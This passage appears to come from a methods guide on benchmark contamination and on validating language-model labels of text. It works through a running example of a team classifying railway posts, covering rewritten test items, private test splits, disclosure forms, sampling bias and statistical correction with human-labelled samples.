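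Sun and colleagues ran three detection tests on 14 open models, which takes less work than searching the training data, and kept the 10 models that passed every test on every benchmark. Such tests often miss exposure, so passing them is weaker evidence than a search that finds nothing. They also included RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and places that was released in December 2024. The models were very unlikely to have seen it.

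### Adding rewritten versions

A model that has memorised a post's label may do worse on a reworded version of the post with the same label. The team can therefore reword each post and compare the model's scores on the original and reworded versions. However, it is difficult to change the wording without changing anything else.

Suppose a language model rewrites "Smith should resign, and we want our money back" as "Smith's leadership has been disappointing, and refunds would be welcome". The post still names someone responsible, but the demand is now so mild that a coder might label it a report rather than a complaint. A version that began "I wish to make a complaint" would be easier to classify than the original because it contains the label.

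Sun and colleagues give examples of both problems. One rewriting method turned a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction into a request to compare that reaction with others of its type, which is much harder. Another set the question "At what age can you vote?" in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

They propose two measures for judging a rewriting method:

- **Fidelity** is the share of items on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the rewritten version.
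- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten items on which the clean model gets the same result as a contaminated copy of it, which has trained on the original items.

Leaving the items alone gives perfect fidelity but may give poor resistance. Replacing them with unrelated questions does the opposite.

Sun and colleagues tested 20 methods on five question-answering benchmarks, using 10 models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. These are some of the results for MMLU after one pass through the test items, mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions:

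| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about the facts and basic ideas | 0.655 | 0.971 |

Sun and colleagues found that light rewording hardly made benchmarks more resistant to contamination. None of the 16 methods meant to preserve meaning significantly raised resistance on every benchmark, compared with no rewriting. The four methods that wrote new questions raised resistance on both benchmarks where they were tried, but their fidelity was so low that they in effect produced a different test.

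Resistance is an imperfect measure of contamination because it counts every changed result, whatever the cause. The contaminated models had also trained on 20,000 instructions that the clean models hadn't, so some answers would probably have changed even without a leak.

Rewriting did better in the experiment closest to the train team's task. Zhao and colleagues rewrote five classification datasets, three of them made up of tweets. One version changed only the wording. The other also replaced people and events with ones from recent news, while keeping the label. They trained eight open models on each task's training examples, with and without the labelled test items, and measured how much the leak raised macro-F1:

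| Version of the test | Average gain from the leak | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6 points | 4.7 to 10.7 |
| Reworded | 2.0 points | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Reworded with new facts | 1.0 point | 0.4 to 1.6 |

Rewriting removed most, but not all, of the inflation. The description leaves unclear whether the leaked items were always the originals, which matters because a model trained on the rewritten items would be a different case. Five researchers rated 94% to 97% of a sample of the updated items as accurate, so a few per cent of the new labels may be wrong.

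The study also shows how easily a change in difficulty can look like contamination. With no added training, open models scored 3.6% lower on the updated datasets and closed models 5.4% lower. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the closed models may be more contaminated. But their prompts asked for "really complex and difficult" sentences, which would lower scores even for models that had never seen the originals.

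### Comparing the two versions post by post

Errors on individual items can cancel out in an average score. Hou and colleagues measured this effect by training Llama 2 on half the test questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then applying methods that suppress memorised answers. For each question, they sampled 50 answers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. One method reduced the gap between the contaminated and clean models' average scores from 32 points to 2. On individual questions, however, the two models' chances of answering correctly still differed by 29 points on average, compared with 33 without the method.

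Those last two figures give equal weight to each level of difficulty. Without that weighting, a method could score well by making the model fail every question, since the clean model fails most of the time too. With equal weight on every question, the difference fell from 38 points to 19, so the method removed about half the error by that measure, compared with about a tenth when difficulty levels are weighted equally. Its average score was misleading by both measures.

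In a study of ways to correct a model's output, Hou and colleagues also trained some models on paraphrased questions and tested them on the originals. These models differed from clean ones by 19 to 25 points per question, compared with 21 to 33 points after training on exact copies. Not all of this difference is memorisation, because the figures count changes in either direction and include questions that never leaked. Still, the figures give little reason to think that rewording alone makes a leaked item safe.

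The train team can check its rewritten posts as follows:

1. It decides which kinds of change to allow before it scores any model. Each new version has to keep whatever the codebook uses, such as who is responsible and what the author demands.
2. Two coders label the new versions without seeing the originals or their gold labels. The team repairs or drops any version that gets a different label.
3. The team runs a model that can't have trained on the originals on both versions and compares the results post by post. A large difference means that the rewriting changed the difficulty.
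4. It reports both scores, with an interval for the difference.

The second step costs almost as much as labelling a new dataset, so a team short of money may want to rewrite only some of the posts. If a language model writes the new versions, it should run on the team's computer or under terms that bar the provider from training on the text.

The interval should use the fact that both scores come from the same posts. Let *b* be the number of posts that the model gets right only in the original wording, *c* the number it gets right only in the new wording, and *n* the number of pairs. The difference and its 95% interval are

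$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the model gets 820 originals and 805 new versions right, with *b* = 55 and *c* = 40. The difference is 1.5 points, plus or minus 1.9. Treating the scores as coming from two separate sets of posts would widen the margin to 3.4 points, enough to hide a modest effect.

Testing more models makes a false alarm more likely. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, compared 12 models on original and reworded problems. o1-mini scored 4.0 points lower on the reworded problems, with a margin of 3.6, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the 12 comparisons. If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%.

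Equal scores on the original and rewritten posts don't rule out contamination either, because easier wording in the rewritten posts can hide its effect. The team can guard against this by measuring the gap between the two scores now, on models that can't have seen the posts, and keeping the rewritten posts private. Suppose the gap is 1.5 points today, and a model released after publication gets 93% of the originals and 86% of the rewritten posts right. Its 7-point gap is 5.5 points larger than differences in wording would explain. Exposure may have raised its score on the originals by more than 5.5 points, because training on the originals can also raise the score on the rewritten posts.

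### How long a public benchmark stays new

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real bug reports, each with tests that a correct fix should pass. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Eighteen months later, OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

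One reason was that models had already been exposed to the problems. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over as many as 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so it's unknown how much exposure inflated the scores.

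The other reason was faults in the problems themselves. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was missing from the problem description. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply that name, so faulty tests can add to the advantage that exposure gives.

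The benchmark's material had also been public for longer than the 18 months. Its problems came from an earlier version published in 2023, and the bug reports and fixes were already on the projects' websites when the benchmark was released. GPT-5.2 solved one problem after recalling a detail that also appears in a project's release notes, so it could have learned the detail without seeing the benchmark. The train team's labels, by contrast, don't exist until the team creates them, so the team can choose how to release them.

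### At release

Several precautions can delay or reveal exposure to the labels:

| Practice | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a random part private | Training on those labels | Training on the public posts or on similar labelled data | Outsiders can't check the private labels |
| Encrypting the file and giving users the password | Automatic collection of readable copies | A user reposting the opened file | An extra step for each user |
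| Putting a unique random string in the file | Training by developers who filter out files with the string | Copies without the string, and developers who don't filter | Almost none |
| Collecting new posts regularly | Earlier leaks affecting the new score | Task contamination | Repeated labelling, and scores that are hard to compare over time |

OpenAI recommends protecting datasets with passwords and strictly filtering for marker strings. The argument for both is based on how crawlers and filters work, so their benefit in practice is uncertain. A marker string also helps detect exposure, because a later model that can complete a random 32-character string has almost certainly trained on the file or a copy of it.

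Filters work best on exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing these can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions in the training data. For example, a filter for the marker string would miss a blog article that explains why the team labelled one of the dataset's posts as a report.

A private part is most useful if the team chooses it at random. Suppose the team publishes 800 of 1,000 posts with their labels and keeps the labels of the other 200 private. A later model classifies 93% of the published posts correctly and 82% of the private ones. The 11-point gap, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, estimates the inflation on the published posts, because random selection makes the two groups equally hard on average. Testing a closed model on the private posts requires sending it the texts, so each test risks exposing them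 before the next one.

### Private benchmarks and saturation

One study seems to undermine the case for private test sets. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation. In this study, a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest that seems achievable. By the study's index, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

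But only four of the benchmarks were private, so the study can't show that keeping a test private makes no difference. Even if exactly two of those four were saturated, the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Saturation also differs from contamination. If five models each label 97% of the train posts correctly by reading them, the test is saturated even though nothing has leaked. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can mean models have mastered a task. If one model trained on the labels and scores 97% while the others score about 80%, the test is contaminated, but the gap in scores makes it look less saturated.

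The index also depends heavily on how it treats sample size. It is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{fifth-best score}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with *n* items had only √*n*, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. If the best model scored 82% on the 1,000 posts and the fifth-best 78%, the index would be 0.85, which they class as high saturation. With the usual standard error, the index would be below 0.01, or very low. They report that both methods rank benchmarks similarly but put only 18% of them in the same class.

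### Releasing texts that models can't learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious idea, which is to publish a test in a form that works for testing but not for training. When a language model reads a prompt, each layer computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token, and the model uses these numbers to write its answer. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish the numbers, together with the last token's state just before the final layer, and withhold the text. Ordinary training needs the tokens themselves, because it teaches the model to predict each one from those before it.

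The gold labels would stay in plain text, on the reasoning that a label is of little use without its post. To test a different model, an evaluator would convert the "anchor" model's numbers into the new model's internal format.

The proposal faces serious obstacles. Translation errors would lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability, and services for closed models generally accept text, not internal values. The text may also be easy to recover, because in the first layer of a standard model, the values for a token depend only on that token and its position. Anyone with the anchor model could calculate these values for every token in its vocabulary and look up the matches, unless that layer was disguised before release.

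This form of release would still keep readable text away from crawlers, but encryption does the same with much less effort. Neither method can hide the text of the train posts, which is already on the web, so only the link between each post and its label is worth protecting.

### A disclosure for the 1,000 posts

Angulo and colleagues propose a four-field form to accompany a single reported score. Its fields record results by subgroup, the effort put into getting good answers from the model, the controls against each of the five types of contamination, and whether others can produce fresh items. Each type of contamination is marked as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable.

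An entry marked "unknown" should include the reason. Outsiders may have no way to verify the fact, the team may not have checked it, or it may be confidential. Readers can then tell whether the gap is the team's fault.

Suppose the train team tested a closed model that its provider released in September 2026. A short disclosure could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subgroups | Reports 90% ± 2.6 (500 posts), complaints 80% ± 5.0 (250), requests 87% ± 5.4 (150), other 40% ± 9.6 (100). Overall 82% ± 2.4. We chose these groups before scoring. |
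| Effort | Model version of September 2026, default settings. Codebook and one post per request, one attempt. We chose the best of six prompts on 100 separate trial posts. |
| Direct contamination | Controlled. We created the labels in November and never sent them to the service or put them online. |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown (unverifiable). The posts have been public since October. The provider states a June cutoff, but we can't confirm that the weights are unchanged since release. |
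| Temporal contamination | Not applicable. No label depends on a later event. |
| Distributional contamination | Not controlled. The model may have trained on other labelled complaints. Accuracy on reworded posts was 80.5%, a difference of 1.5 ± 1.9 points. |
| Acquired contamination | Not applicable. The model had no web access, files or other tools. |
| Fresh items | We publish the search terms, codebook and coder instructions, so others can collect and label new posts. Scores of models released after our file goes online may not be comparable. |

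Including a model that the team had downloaded before October would let them mark derivative contamination as "controlled" for that model, because the posts didn't exist when the developer published the weights.

Calling distributional contamination "controlled" would be too generous here, although the form's rule would also have allowed it because the team reports the difference between original and reworded posts. The reworded posts are still complaints, so a model trained on bus passengers' complaints would have the same advantage on both versions.

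The form's rules are easy to get wrong. In the example that Angulo and colleagues print, acquired contamination is marked "controlled", but the record lists no monitoring of the test environment's boundary. They note that the entry should be "unknown" under the rules and that their validation software flags the error.

Outsiders can't check most of these entries, and a careless team could write "controlled" for all five types of contamination. Angulo and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether teams fill in the form consistently. The form would still add information that is usually missing now. None of the 38 documents in their audit addressed all five types.

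## Which texts and conclusions a measured accuracy supports

The train team measured 82% accuracy for one model on 1,000 posts. In step 4 of its reasoning, the team applies that figure to other posts. It will probably also use the model's labels to draw conclusions about the railway, such as that complaints fell after a timetable change. Exposure can undermine either inference, but so can ordinary mistakes by a model that has never seen any of the texts.

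### When exposure biases a score

Ludwig and colleagues, who showed that GPT-4o could recite some congressional bills, also worked out when a score on a sample holds for the target texts, which are the texts a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The score is too high if the sample has a larger share of texts from the training data than the target texts do and the model does better on those texts, but not if only one of these conditions is true.

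In symbols, let *Dᵣ* be 1 if the researcher samples text *r*. Let *Tᵣ* record whether the text could have entered the training data, and *tᵣ* whether it actually did. The condition depends on the ratio

$$w_r = \frac{P(T_r = t_r \mid D_r = 1)}{P(T_r = t_r)} = \frac{P(D_r = 1 \mid T_r = t_r)}{P(D_r = 1)}$$

Ludwig and colleagues use the first fraction. The second is equal by Bayes' rule and easier to read. It is the factor by which knowing whether the model trained on a text changes the probability that the researcher samples it. If sampling is independent of exposure, *wᵣ* is 1.

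Ludwig and colleagues state the condition for any measure of error. For accuracy, with *N* target texts that all count equally, and *aᵣ* equal to 1 if the model labels text *r* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, the bias is

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}(w_r - 1)\,a_r$$

Suppose 10% of the target posts, with their labels, had been in the model's training data. The model classifies 95% of these exposed posts correctly and 70% of the others, so its accuracy on all the target posts is 72.5%. If the team collects its sample from widely quoted posts, 30% of the sample might be exposed. Then *w* is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for exposed posts and 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for the rest. The bias is 0.1 × 2 × 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.70, or about 5 percentage points, so the team would measure an accuracy of 77.5%.

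This bias differs from inflation, which is how much higher the model scores than an unexposed version of itself would. The leakage condition concerns the same model's accuracy on two sets of texts, so a score can be inflated and still match the model's accuracy on the target texts.

### Four ways to meet the condition

Ludwig and colleagues describe four research designs that meet the condition:

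| Design | Their example | Why the bias is zero | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later texts, fixed model | Predicting share prices from news published after a model's weights | No target text was in the training data | Texts from the period sampled, and later ones if they are similar |
| Confidential documents | Predicting pretrial release from case notes | No target text was ever public | Documents from the same source |
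| Random sample from a known corpus | Predicting citations of economics papers from 2000 to 2020 | A random draw ignores exposure | That corpus, with its exposure |
| Complete population | Describing which bills passed between 1973 and 2016 | There is no sampling | Those texts only |

The first design is the strongest for a team that wants to label future posts. The second depends on where the documents have appeared, and its condition doesn't cover other documents that contain the answer. For example, a case note may be secret even though a newspaper has reported the defendant's release. The model's accuracy on a random sample of old notes would still be correct for old notes, but it would overstate accuracy on cases that no judge has decided yet.

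The third design selects papers at random, so it can't favour papers that the model has read, and the bias is zero whatever the developer put in the training data. But a model that remembers which papers became famous will predict the citations of old papers very well, and the measured accuracy will include that advantage. The accuracy is correct for papers from 2000 to 2020. It is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the citations of a paper published next month, which is the more likely reason for building such a model.

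The fourth design supports even less. A researcher who has every bill from 1973 to 2016 can describe patterns among those bills, but the calculation gives no basis for a claim about the next Congress.

### An archive and next month's posts

Whether exposure is harmful can depend on the purpose. Suppose the train team wants to label an archive of 50,000 old posts. A website that has since closed published labels for a fifth of them, using the team's codebook, and the model's training data included that website. The model labels 95% of those posts correctly and 70% of the others.

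A random sample of 1,000 posts from the archive will contain about 200 exposed ones, so the team will measure an accuracy of about 75%. That figure is right for the team's purpose, because about 37,500 of the 50,000 labels will match the coders' judgment. As a forecast of the model's accuracy on next month's posts, 75% would be about 5 points too high, assuming the new posts are as hard as the unexposed old ones. For that forecast, the team needs a sample of posts that the model can't have trained on.

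Exposure can still distort conclusions about an archive if it is uneven. Suppose a quarter of the posts in both 2024 and 2025 are complaints, but the leaked labels were all for 2024. The model labels the 2024 posts almost perfectly and classifies 25% as complaints. In 2025 it finds only 60% of the complaints and mislabels 4% of the other posts as complaints, which gives a total of 18%. The share of complaints would seem to have fallen by 7 percentage points when it had not changed. The overall accuracy measured on a random sample would be correct but would not reveal the problem.

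A change in the mix of posts can also alter accuracy, as in the comparison of the two Octobers. If half of the posts were complaints after a fare rise, the team could recalculate accuracy from its figures for each category. With 30% reports, 50% complaints, 10% requests and 10% others, the result is about 80%. This assumes that the model still gets 80% of complaints right, but complaints about fares may be harder to classify than complaints about delays. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) makes the general point about simulated survey respondents that reweighting stays biased if the two populations differ in how they respond as well as in their make-up.

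### Wrong conclusions from uncontaminated labels

Researchers usually label texts to learn whether one group differs from another, and a fairly accurate model can still give the wrong answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures how often this happens. It uses 37 annotation tasks from published research, including judging stance, hate speech and the ideology of party manifestos, and 13 million labels produced by 18 models with five to seven prompts per task.

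They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One hypothesis was that tweets containing the word "Trump" are more likely than other tweets to present content moderation as a problem. For each hypothesis, they ran the same logistic regression with the human labels and with the model's labels. They counted the model's conclusion as wrong if only one regression showed a significant difference at the 5% level, or if both did but in opposite directions.

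| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover hypotheses where they showed one. The overall figure weights both kinds equally, so GPT-4o's 31% is the average of 26% and about 36%. Across all the models, the overall figure ranged from 31% to 50%.

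Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count an error, although the two estimates may be almost identical. False positives were most common near the threshold, at close to 70%. But error rates remained substantial far from it, and the results changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human-label results. They also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier for the models. The models they tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so error rates may now be lower.

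Contamination is an unlikely cause. Baumann and colleagues chose datasets with publicly available labels, so some models may well have been exposed to those labels, but this exposure would normally have brought the models' labels closer to the human ones.

A model with high accuracy can still distort a comparison between groups if its errors fall unevenly across them. Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 posts correctly, and all 50 errors are among the 100 posts written at weekends. Its accuracy is 95%, yet the share of complaints at weekends could be wrong by 50 points. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) claim in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that a model with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount. This is a fair warning about comparisons and regressions, but it is too strong for a simple share, because errors on 5% of the posts can't move the overall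 share of complaints by more than 5 points.

Baumann and colleagues found that, on one task that sorts essays into two classes, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 of 0.93 but still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Overall, higher F1 predicted fewer wrong conclusions, but only weakly. All the predictors they tried, including the task, the model, the F1 score and the distance from the significance threshold, together explained only 15% of the variation in errors.

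### Different prompts, different findings

The choice of model and the choice of prompt can each change the result. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts that were meant to be equivalent and used them to sort 500 questions by the type of answer each calls for, such as a person, a number or a location. Across the prompts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

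GPT-4o mini was most accurate when prompted to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer, and least accurate when asked what kind of answer someone who asked the question would expect. Both prompts listed the label names without definitions, so the models had to infer the boundary between labels such as "entity" and "description". A codebook defining the labels might have narrowed the range of accuracy across prompts. Taking the majority label across ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and made the results much more stable, but it cost ten times as much.

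In *Navigating the Prompt Space*, Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with every combination of label descriptions, worked examples and short notes on difficult cases. One note covered abortion, which the codebook for congressional bills puts under civil rights but the models tended to put under health. A little extra context brought most of the gain in accuracy, and adding more sometimes lowered it. In more than half of the configurations for classifying bills, the models did better with several titles in one prompt than with one at a time. A team that measures accuracy with one post per request therefore can't assume the same accuracy if it later sends posts in batches to save money.

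Gunes and colleagues' second task was to classify whether survey answers express emotion. Because the labels were created after the models' training cutoffs, they conclude that the dataset could not have been in the training data. That is true of the labels, but the answers themselves might have been. On this task, the same prompt could produce different labels on different runs, even at temperature zero.

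These differences affect the findings. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts each, and then estimated how the labels related to share returns. The estimated relationship changed in size and even in direction depending on the model and prompt.

A dishonest researcher could exploit this. Baumann and colleagues found that 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels showed a false difference under at least one combination of model and prompt, and 68% of the real differences were reversed under at least one. Each task had roughly 100 combinations, so some of these errors would occur by chance alone. The figures measure how often someone searching through the combinations could find a wrong result. An honest team that tries many prompts and keeps the one with the most interesting result runs the same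 risk to a lesser degree.

One remedy is to commit to the prompt and the analysis before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) took seven configurations that had produced false findings on one model and ran them on the next eligible model released. Six of the seven false findings disappeared. The sample is small, and this test would not catch a mistake that successive models share.

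### When the gold labels are wrong

Errors in the gold labels also limit what accuracy can show. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a model that labels every text correctly scores 95%, while one that has memorised the gold labels scores 100%.

Coders who work through large batches can miss many labels that apply. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about what a text reveals about its speaker, an expert reviewed texts on which the human and model labels disagreed. When the original coders applied a label, they were usually right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels. But they often found only about half of the texts that deserved a given label. For example, they missed that someone who remarks in Italian that a dish doesn't look vegetarian is probably vegetarian. Their recall over all texts was presumably higher, because the review concentrated on disputed cases.

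Experts can't always resolve disagreements between a model's labels and the gold labels. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three experts compared GPT-4's labels with the gold labels for 101 texts where the two differed. Each expert favored each set about equally often. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.44, so their review couldn't show which set was better.

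Wrong labels matter most when models are close to the top of a benchmark. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence, points out that a few memorised labels could determine which of two models one point apart ranks higher. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, reports a case that looks like memorisation. One leading reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels on 78% of the items that his method identified as mislabelled, compared with 38% for similar models. Land notes that heavy tuning towards the benchmark could have the same effect as training on it.

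Some texts may have no single correct label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and independently labelled 100 texts per question. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts using the same codebooks. On the seven questions where the humans agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the humans' average was 0.28, and the same models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44.

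Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the first seven questions, the models matched a human coder 89% of the time when the other two human coders agreed, and 66% when they didn't. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote a vague codebook, which raised agreement among the human coders from 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the recent models too.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a disagreement with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. That is reasonable, but their human standard was low because the coders had no training in the individual topics and never discussed difficult cases. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Equal agreement also doesn't mean equal errors, since three people's different mistakes may partly cancel out, while a model can repeat the same mistake across 10,000 texts.

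If a team can identify the ambiguous texts, it can report a category's share as a range. Suppose 20% of posts are clearly complaints and another 10% could defensibly be labeled either way. The share of complaints is then between 20% and 30%, however the model or the coders label the ambiguous posts.

### Correcting the model's total

A validation sample is a random part of the texts to be studied, which humans label as well as the model. It lets a team keep the model's labels for all the texts and correct their average error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the method, known as prediction-powered inference:

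$$\text{estimated share} = \text{model's share over all texts} + \text{mean of (human label} - \text{model label) in the sample}$$

Suppose the train team wants to know what share of 10,000 posts mention overcrowding, and the model labels 30% of them as mentioning it. The coders label a random sample of 400 posts. In that sample, the model labels 31% as mentioning overcrowding and the coders label 26%. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 30% + (26% − 31%) = 25%.

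The standard error depends on the model's mistakes. In the sample, the model wrongly included 28 posts (7%) and missed 8 (2%). If *p* is the model's share over all *n* posts, *m* is the size of the sample, and *f₊* and *f₋* are the shares of false positives and false negatives in it, then

$$\text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{f_+ + f_- - (f_+ - f_-)^2}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0875}{400}} \approx 0.0155$$

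or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 28%. The 400 human labels on their own would give 26% with a standard error of 2.2 points, and the team would need about 800 of them to match the precision of the combined estimate. (The formula strictly assumes that the 400 posts are separate from the 10,000, which makes little difference here.)

The team doesn't need to know whether any of the 10,000 posts were in the model's training data. If some were, a random sample will contain them in about the same proportion, and the correction will reflect the errors the model actually made.

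With a poor model, the correction can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. If the model were wrong on a quarter of the posts, with as many false positives as false negatives, the standard error would rise to about 2.5 points. A refinement multiplies the model's contribution by a weight between 0, which leaves only the human labels, and 1, which gives the formula above. In the overcrowding example, the best weight is about 0.7 and lowers the standard error to 1.4 points.

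Researchers disagree about how much this helps in practice. Ludwig and colleagues tested a version of the correction for regression, using the topics of congressional bills that trained coders had already labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them, and compared the results with those from human labels on all 10,000 bills in the study. Estimates from the model's labels alone were often badly biased. The corrected estimates were close to unbiased and were always more accurate, on average, than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Using 125 human labels instead of 250 gave similar results.

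Baumann and colleagues found less benefit from correction. Two correction methods brought false positives down towards the expected 5%, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than analyses that mixed human and model labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors. The two studies measure success differently, and an estimate can move closer to the truth without becoming statistically significant, but this may not explain the whole disagreement. A team can use its own sample to calculate the standard error with and without the model's labels, and use the model only if it lowers the error.

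### Correcting a comparison

A correction to the overall share doesn't fix a comparison between groups. Suppose a team has 5,000 posts about each of two lines, and the model finds overcrowding in 30% of the posts about each line. In human-labeled samples of 200 posts per line, the model overstates the share by 2 points on the first line and by 8 on the second. The corrected shares are 28% and 22%, so the lines differ by 6 points where the model showed no difference. The margin of error on that difference is also about 6 points, so the team would need more human labels to be confident that the lines differ.

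For a regression, Ludwig and colleagues propose the same idea. The team regresses the model's errors on the variable of interest in the validation sample, and subtracts the result from the estimate based on the model's labels. (Their printed formula adds it, but their definitions and explanation require subtraction.)

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) shows why an average error rate isn't enough. The study used language models to label hostility in online discussions and track how it changes through a thread. The models tended to rate comments as more hostile when they addressed someone as "you", which created an apparent escalation that human labels didn't support. Correcting for the models' overall error rates didn't remove this escalation, because the errors depended on a comment's place in the conversation. The study recommends drawing a separate validation sample from each part of the structure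 being studied and reporting the result based on human labels.

### A validation sample from the wrong texts

The correction works because the labelled sample comes from the texts that the team wants to describe. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) states that the model's average in the labelled sample and its average over all the texts must estimate the same quantity. If they do, the model's error cancels out.

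Labelling 400 posts takes time, so the team might use an existing labelled set instead. Suppose another project has published posts labelled by whether they are about overcrowding, and the model's training data included them. The model makes six mistakes on 400 of those posts, four false positives and two false negatives. In the team's own 10,000 posts, the true share about overcrowding is 25%.

| Source of the 400 posts | Model's share | Coders' share | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
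|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of the 10,000 | 31% | 26% | 25% | 22% to 28% |
| Published set that the model trained on | 26.5% | 26% | 29.5% | 28% to 31% |

The model appears almost free of error on the published set, so the correction removes only half a point of a 5-point error. Using the published set also makes the interval half as wide, and the interval excludes the true share. Using 4,000 published posts would narrow the interval further but leave the estimate just as wrong.

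Convenience samples can also give misleading error rates, even when the model has never seen the texts before. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) estimates how much of what users see on a platform breaks its rules. If the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts, error rates from a convenience sample will give the wrong correction to that estimate.

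*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) finds no general solution among existing methods for samples that differ from the target texts, and proposes estimators for cases where the two sets contain different mixes of texts. These would help if the published set simply had more long posts, but they wouldn't correct for exposure, since a model can label two posts of the same length and subject differently only because it has memorised one of them. A team can't reweight for that unless it knows which posts the model has seen.

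The train team can use its 1,000 labelled posts as a validation sample for October if it drew them at random from all the October posts. It needs a new random sample for November. If it changes the model or the prompt, it can keep the human labels and rerun the classification on the same posts, as long as any new model wasn't trained on them.
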